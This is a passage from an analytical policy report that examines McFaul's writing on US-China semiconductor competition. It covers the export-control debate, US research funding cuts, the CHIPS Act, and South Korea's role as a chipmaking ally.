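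Sixteen chips at the January ceiling come to 336,000 TPP, less than 3 percent of the department's threshold for significance. The rule will affect the compute available to large Chinese labs, and so the first route, more than it will affect a laboratory that wants a single server. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called the rule "an important step" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). McFaul has no known published comment on the rule.

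Although the November rule tightened some controls, it also formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. The Trump administration had declined to enforce that system since May 2025.

### Whether controls speed up self-sufficiency

Huang also argued that restricting exports would only make Beijing build its own chip industry faster. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, written by opponents of chip sales, lists related claims by advocates of sales. Some say that Chinese chips already match American ones, so the controls have failed. Some say that the United States should sell China large quantities to keep it "addicted" to American technology and hold back Chinese rivals. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because a country that already has equally good chips has little reason to keep depending on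 American ones.

The claim that China has caught up is also the weaker of the two. Speakers in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* expect China to make a chip as good as the H100 only in the last quarter of 2027, about five years after Nvidia. Bresnick, writing without McFaul in June 2026, replied that Beijing would rather use domestic chips but that China does not make enough good ones. This evidence shows that controls still deprive Chinese developers of chips they need, but it leaves open whether China would be trying as hard to replace American chips if the controls had never existed. McFaul and Bresnick do not address that question in their April article.

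The H200 episode is the nearest thing to a test of whether chip sales make China dependent on the US. When Washington offered a much better chip, Beijing restricted imports to protect its drive for self-sufficiency, even though Chinese companies wanted more compute. If sales created dependence as easily as their advocates suggest, Beijing would have had to let the chips in. But Chinese officials had already learned from three years of controls that Washington could cut off the supply, so the episode doesn't show how Beijing would have behaved if American chips had always been available.

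Controls can reduce the compute that Chinese labs have now but lead to a stronger Chinese chip industry later. The case for accepting that tradeoff is stronger if the next few years of AI development will decide the military balance than if the contest will last several decades. McFaul and Bresnick judge that inaction "risks far graver consequences" than the costs of controls to industry, but they do not estimate either.

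CSET's own 2022 paper, *Silicon Twist*, warned that an embargo on chip exports to China would alienate regional partners and endanger the long-term viability of the American chip industry. It also judged that controls on particular customers were unlikely to keep AI chips from the PLA, and recommended limits based on what a chip can do, with support from allies. The Commerce Department adopted limits of that kind a few months later. The warning therefore counts against a total ban much more than against a performance ceiling, and the January 2026 dispute was largely over how high to set one. The paper also concluded that there were too many unknowns to say with confidence whether Washington should try to manage the PLA's access at all.

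## US domestic policy: research, factories and allies

Export controls can slow China, but they do not expand US research or manufacturing capacity. To do that, Washington has funded scientific research, subsidised domestic chip factories, and shared the work of chipmaking with allies. Of these, McFaul has written most directly about research. He has also written about South Korea, one of the most important US allies in chipmaking. He has published no known assessment of the CHIPS Act.

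### Research

In a March 2025 opinion article for The Hill, *Washington's science cuts are a gift to Beijing*, McFaul argued that the American innovation system was still a core strength in the competition with China and that Washington was giving it away.

McFaul argues that American research funding is a strength by pointing to how often China has copied it. In 1986 Beijing set up a science funding agency inspired by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). In 2010 that agency added a biomedical division modelled on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. In 2014 it began to cover "indirect costs" such as laboratory upkeep and electricity, another practice it learned from American agencies. The copying is good evidence of what Chinese officials admired, but it also means that a rival can reproduce at least part of the advantage. McFaul accepts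 that the American lead is eroding.

In the first weeks of the second Trump administration, the NSF dismissed 10 percent of its staff and planned to lay off up to half, and the NIH proposed to cap its payments for indirect costs at 15 percent. The cap would have limited a form of support that China had copied. A federal court blocked it that April, but McFaul reported that leading universities had already scaled back graduate admissions. He also described a longer decline, with federal research spending at a 25-year low as a share of the economy and the NSF's budget having fallen by 8 percent the year before.

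Companies now pay for most American research and development (R&D). McFaul argues that their money is a poor substitute for government funding because they favour projects with clear and immediate commercial uses. Later figures in Andrews and Shaffer's *Growing Imbalance in U.S. R&D Spending Threatens Long-Term Innovation Leadership* are consistent with this. The United States spent $993 billion on R&D in 2024, and $668 billion of it went to experimental development, which turns existing knowledge into products.

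McFaul also warned that limiting the inflow of talent would almost certainly damage future research. Federal money supports 83,000 graduate students in science and engineering, and he writes that most of the foreign students American universities attract want to stay. That May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio temporarily halted the scheduling of new student visa interviews, as Fortune (2025) reported, and then said the government would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students. NPR quoted McFaul in its coverage of that decision, according to CSET's *Rubio’s move to revoke Chinese students’ visas sparks condemnation* (2025). Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026) goes further than his article and calls reviving the inflow of foreign talent the single most important step for American technology.

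China's leader has said his country is weak in the same areas. In *Speech at the Nationwide S&T Conference*, Xi (2024) told scientists that China's capacity for original innovation was "still relatively weak", that it lacked elite researchers, and that others controlled some key technologies. He called for better-organised basic research, which seeks new knowledge without a particular product in mind, and put integrated circuits first in a list of bottlenecks. The Communist Party journal Qiushi led its April 1, 2025 issue with the speech, as Bishop (2025) noted in *Xi Jinping is investing in China's science and technology research*. Xi did not name the United States, and he had a reason to dwell on weaknesses because he was urging his audience to work harder. The speech still supports McFaul's view that Beijing regards original research as something it has yet to catch up on.

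The United States also spends more than China on basic research, though its lead is shrinking. In their study of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, McFaul and colleagues cite an NSF comparison for 2018, when basic research was 5 percent of China's R&D spending and 16 percent of America's. By 2025 China's share had risen to 7.08 percent, or nearly 280 billion yuan (about $40 billion), according to Xinhua's *China hits record R&D spending, unveils innovation push through 2030* (2026). The American share in 2024 was an estimated 15 percent, based on basic research spending of about $145 billion. That total is calculated from FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of American biology societies, which reports that federal funding of $58.8 billion made up 40.6 percent of US basic research. Comparing the two countries in dollars overstates the American lead, because research costs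 less in China.

Measures of research output are less favourable to the United States. CSIS's *Competing with China's Public R&D Model* reports that the Nature Index, which counts papers in leading journals, gave China a score of 32,122 in 2025 and the United States 22,083. *How China Is Outperforming the United States in Critical Technologies* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, cites the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which tracks highly cited research and puts China ahead in 57 of 64 critical technologies. Such measures predict poorly who will make the next fundamental discovery, but they make it hard to call research in general an American advantage. McFaul's case is stronger for the institutions he describes, such as universities that attract foreign talent and agencies that fund risky work.

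### Factories

The CHIPS Act provided $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for manufacturing incentives and $11 billion for research. It also created a 25 percent tax credit for investment in chip factories, which Congress raised to 35 percent in 2025.

Under the second Trump administration, the government has begun taking shares in return for chip subsidies. In August 2025 Intel, the largest American chipmaker with its own advanced factories, announced that the government would take a 9.9 percent stake for $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion was grant money awarded under the CHIPS Act but not yet paid, and the rest came from a programme to make secure chips for the military. Intel therefore had to give up shares to get much of the money it already expected. Like China's Big Fund, the arrangement makes the state a shareholder, although Washington took no seat on Intel's board.

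In 2026 some of the money also moved away from chip factories. That January, USA Rare Earth, a company that plans to mine rare earths and make magnets, announced a preliminary agreement for $1.6 billion from the CHIPS programme. Most of it would be a loan, and the government would again receive shares.

McFaul doesn't mention the CHIPS Act in his article in The Hill, so any link between his argument and the law is an inference. His argument most clearly supports the $11 billion for research. It also supports a less noticed part of the law, whose full title is the CHIPS and Science Act: the large budget increases it authorised for the NSF. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money each year. The 8 percent cut that McFaul criticised came less than two years after Congress authorised the increases.

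His argument is less relevant to the $39 billion. He writes that Washington should take "a page from China's playbook" and do more to steer investment towards technologies critical for national security. Advanced chips fit that description, so he probably doesn't object in principle to subsidising them. But he doesn't say whether the government should use grants, loans or shares, or whether factories should be among the investments, so we can't tell from his article whether he thinks the Act was good value or the Intel stake was wise.

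McFaul has come closest to the subject in the 2023 brief on South Korea. He and his colleagues suggest continued financial support for moving supply chains to friendly countries ("friendshoring") as a way to soften the effect of export controls on Korean companies. Their example is a factory that Samsung was building in Texas with nearly $1 billion in state and federal subsidies. They do not assess what the subsidies achieved.

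### From research to production

American companies design many of the world's best chips and have them made in Taiwan, so a country can be strong in research without having the factories. American national laboratories also did much of the early work on extreme ultraviolet lithography in the 1990s, partly with money from Intel, but the Dutch company ASML turned it into a product. More money for the laboratories would not have changed that without an American company able and willing to build the machines.

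China is trying to avoid this gap. *America Is Losing the Innovation Race* warns that China increasingly dominates the whole chain from basic research to high-tech manufacturing. The article cites a congressional commission's finding that China's state-directed manufacturing base is "without historic parallel". On this view, Chinese factories could exploit discoveries that American taxpayers paid for.

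McFaul concedes that barriers to commercialisation still slow the movement of technology from universities to industry, and that Congress's annual budgets are poorly suited to large, long projects. He can also reply that cutting research doesn't help build a factory. A subsidised plant makes chips that engineers already know how to make, and it falls behind within a few years unless someone develops the next generation. His examples of what federal research made possible, including the internet and GPS, took decades to produce benefits. This reply is a good defence of research spending, but it doesn't remove the need for a separate factory policy. South Korea, whose state-backed industry makes leading chips, also spends nearly 5 percent of its GDP on R&D.

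The United States can also keep relying on other countries' factories. This is reasonable as long as those countries can still supply it under pressure from China.

### South Korea as a partner

South Korean companies accounted for 16 percent of the value added in the world's chip supply chain in 2021, second only to American companies, according to the 2023 brief. Half of the world's DRAM capacity was in South Korea. But the industry had become closely tied to China, which bought 22 percent of South Korea's chip exports in 2003 and 55 percent in 2010. In 2022, China bought 72 percent of South Korea's memory chip exports. Samsung's plant in Xi'an made around 40 percent of the company's flash memory.

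McFaul and colleagues thought that if Beijing exploited these ties by cutting off Korean memory, it would hurt Chinese buyers too. They also noted that the Korean firms had coped well with earlier shocks. When Japan restricted exports of three essential chemicals in 2019, the firms found other suppliers and stayed competitive. McFaul and colleagues were more worried about the side effects of American policy. They recommended giving Korean chipmakers time to adjust, such as by extending the one-year exemptions that let them keep supplying their Chinese plants with controlled equipment. The Commerce Department made those exemptions indefinite in October 2023, but later withdrew them and moved the companies to annual approvals for 2026.

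In February 2024 McFaul commented on the chip industry for a Wire China article about the challenge Korean chipmakers faced in reducing their long dependence on Chinese manufacturing. In March the National Bureau of Asian Research published his essay on international cooperation, in which he wrote that Washington had announced its October 2022 chip controls alone, but that their success "hinges on the buy-in" of the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea.

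The rest of the essay is mainly about rules for AI. McFaul warned that Washington might take that work to the G7, NATO or the Quad (the US, Australia, India and Japan), none of which includes South Korea. He and the Korean researcher Ahram Moon jointly proposed regular summits, common standards and more research exchanges, but not a division of chip production. Moon's companion essay, *ROK Policies for Innovation and Competitiveness in the Global AI Arena* (2024), describes a South Korean government project to develop domestic AI chips for data centres. South Korea may therefore not be content to supply memory for American processors indefinitely.

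These works describe the industry before the AI boom transformed the memory business. South Korea's chip exports rose 22 percent in 2025 to a record $173.4 billion, driven by demand for AI memory, according to CSIS's *Export Nation or Ecosystem Power*. SK Hynix now has more than half of the high-bandwidth memory market, as Asia Business Daily's *CSIS on South Korea's AI Strategy* reports. Samsung plans to invest about $310 billion in chip factories and other industries in South Korea over five years, according to CEPA's *Korea Rivals Taiwan in Chip Prowess*.

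South Korea's position in logic chips is much weaker. Samsung has less than 10 percent of the market for making other companies' chips, against roughly 70 percent for TSMC, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. The 31 percent in the 2023 brief covered only leading-edge capacity, so it can't be compared with Samsung's market share to measure how far the company has fallen. DIGITIMES reported in February 2026 that a Korean government-funded institute now rates China as more competitive than South Korea in chips other than memory.

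The boom has made South Korea a more valuable partner, but China has found a more precise way to put pressure on it. ITIF's *South Korea Should Choose Friends Over Foes for Semiconductor Production* (2025) explains that China's licensing of materials lets Beijing trace where they end up, and that Beijing could then deny licences to Korean companies for supplying American ones such as Nvidia. Losing Korean memory chips would still hurt China, as McFaul and colleagues argued in 2023, but licences let Beijing threaten particular sales without cutting off the whole trade.
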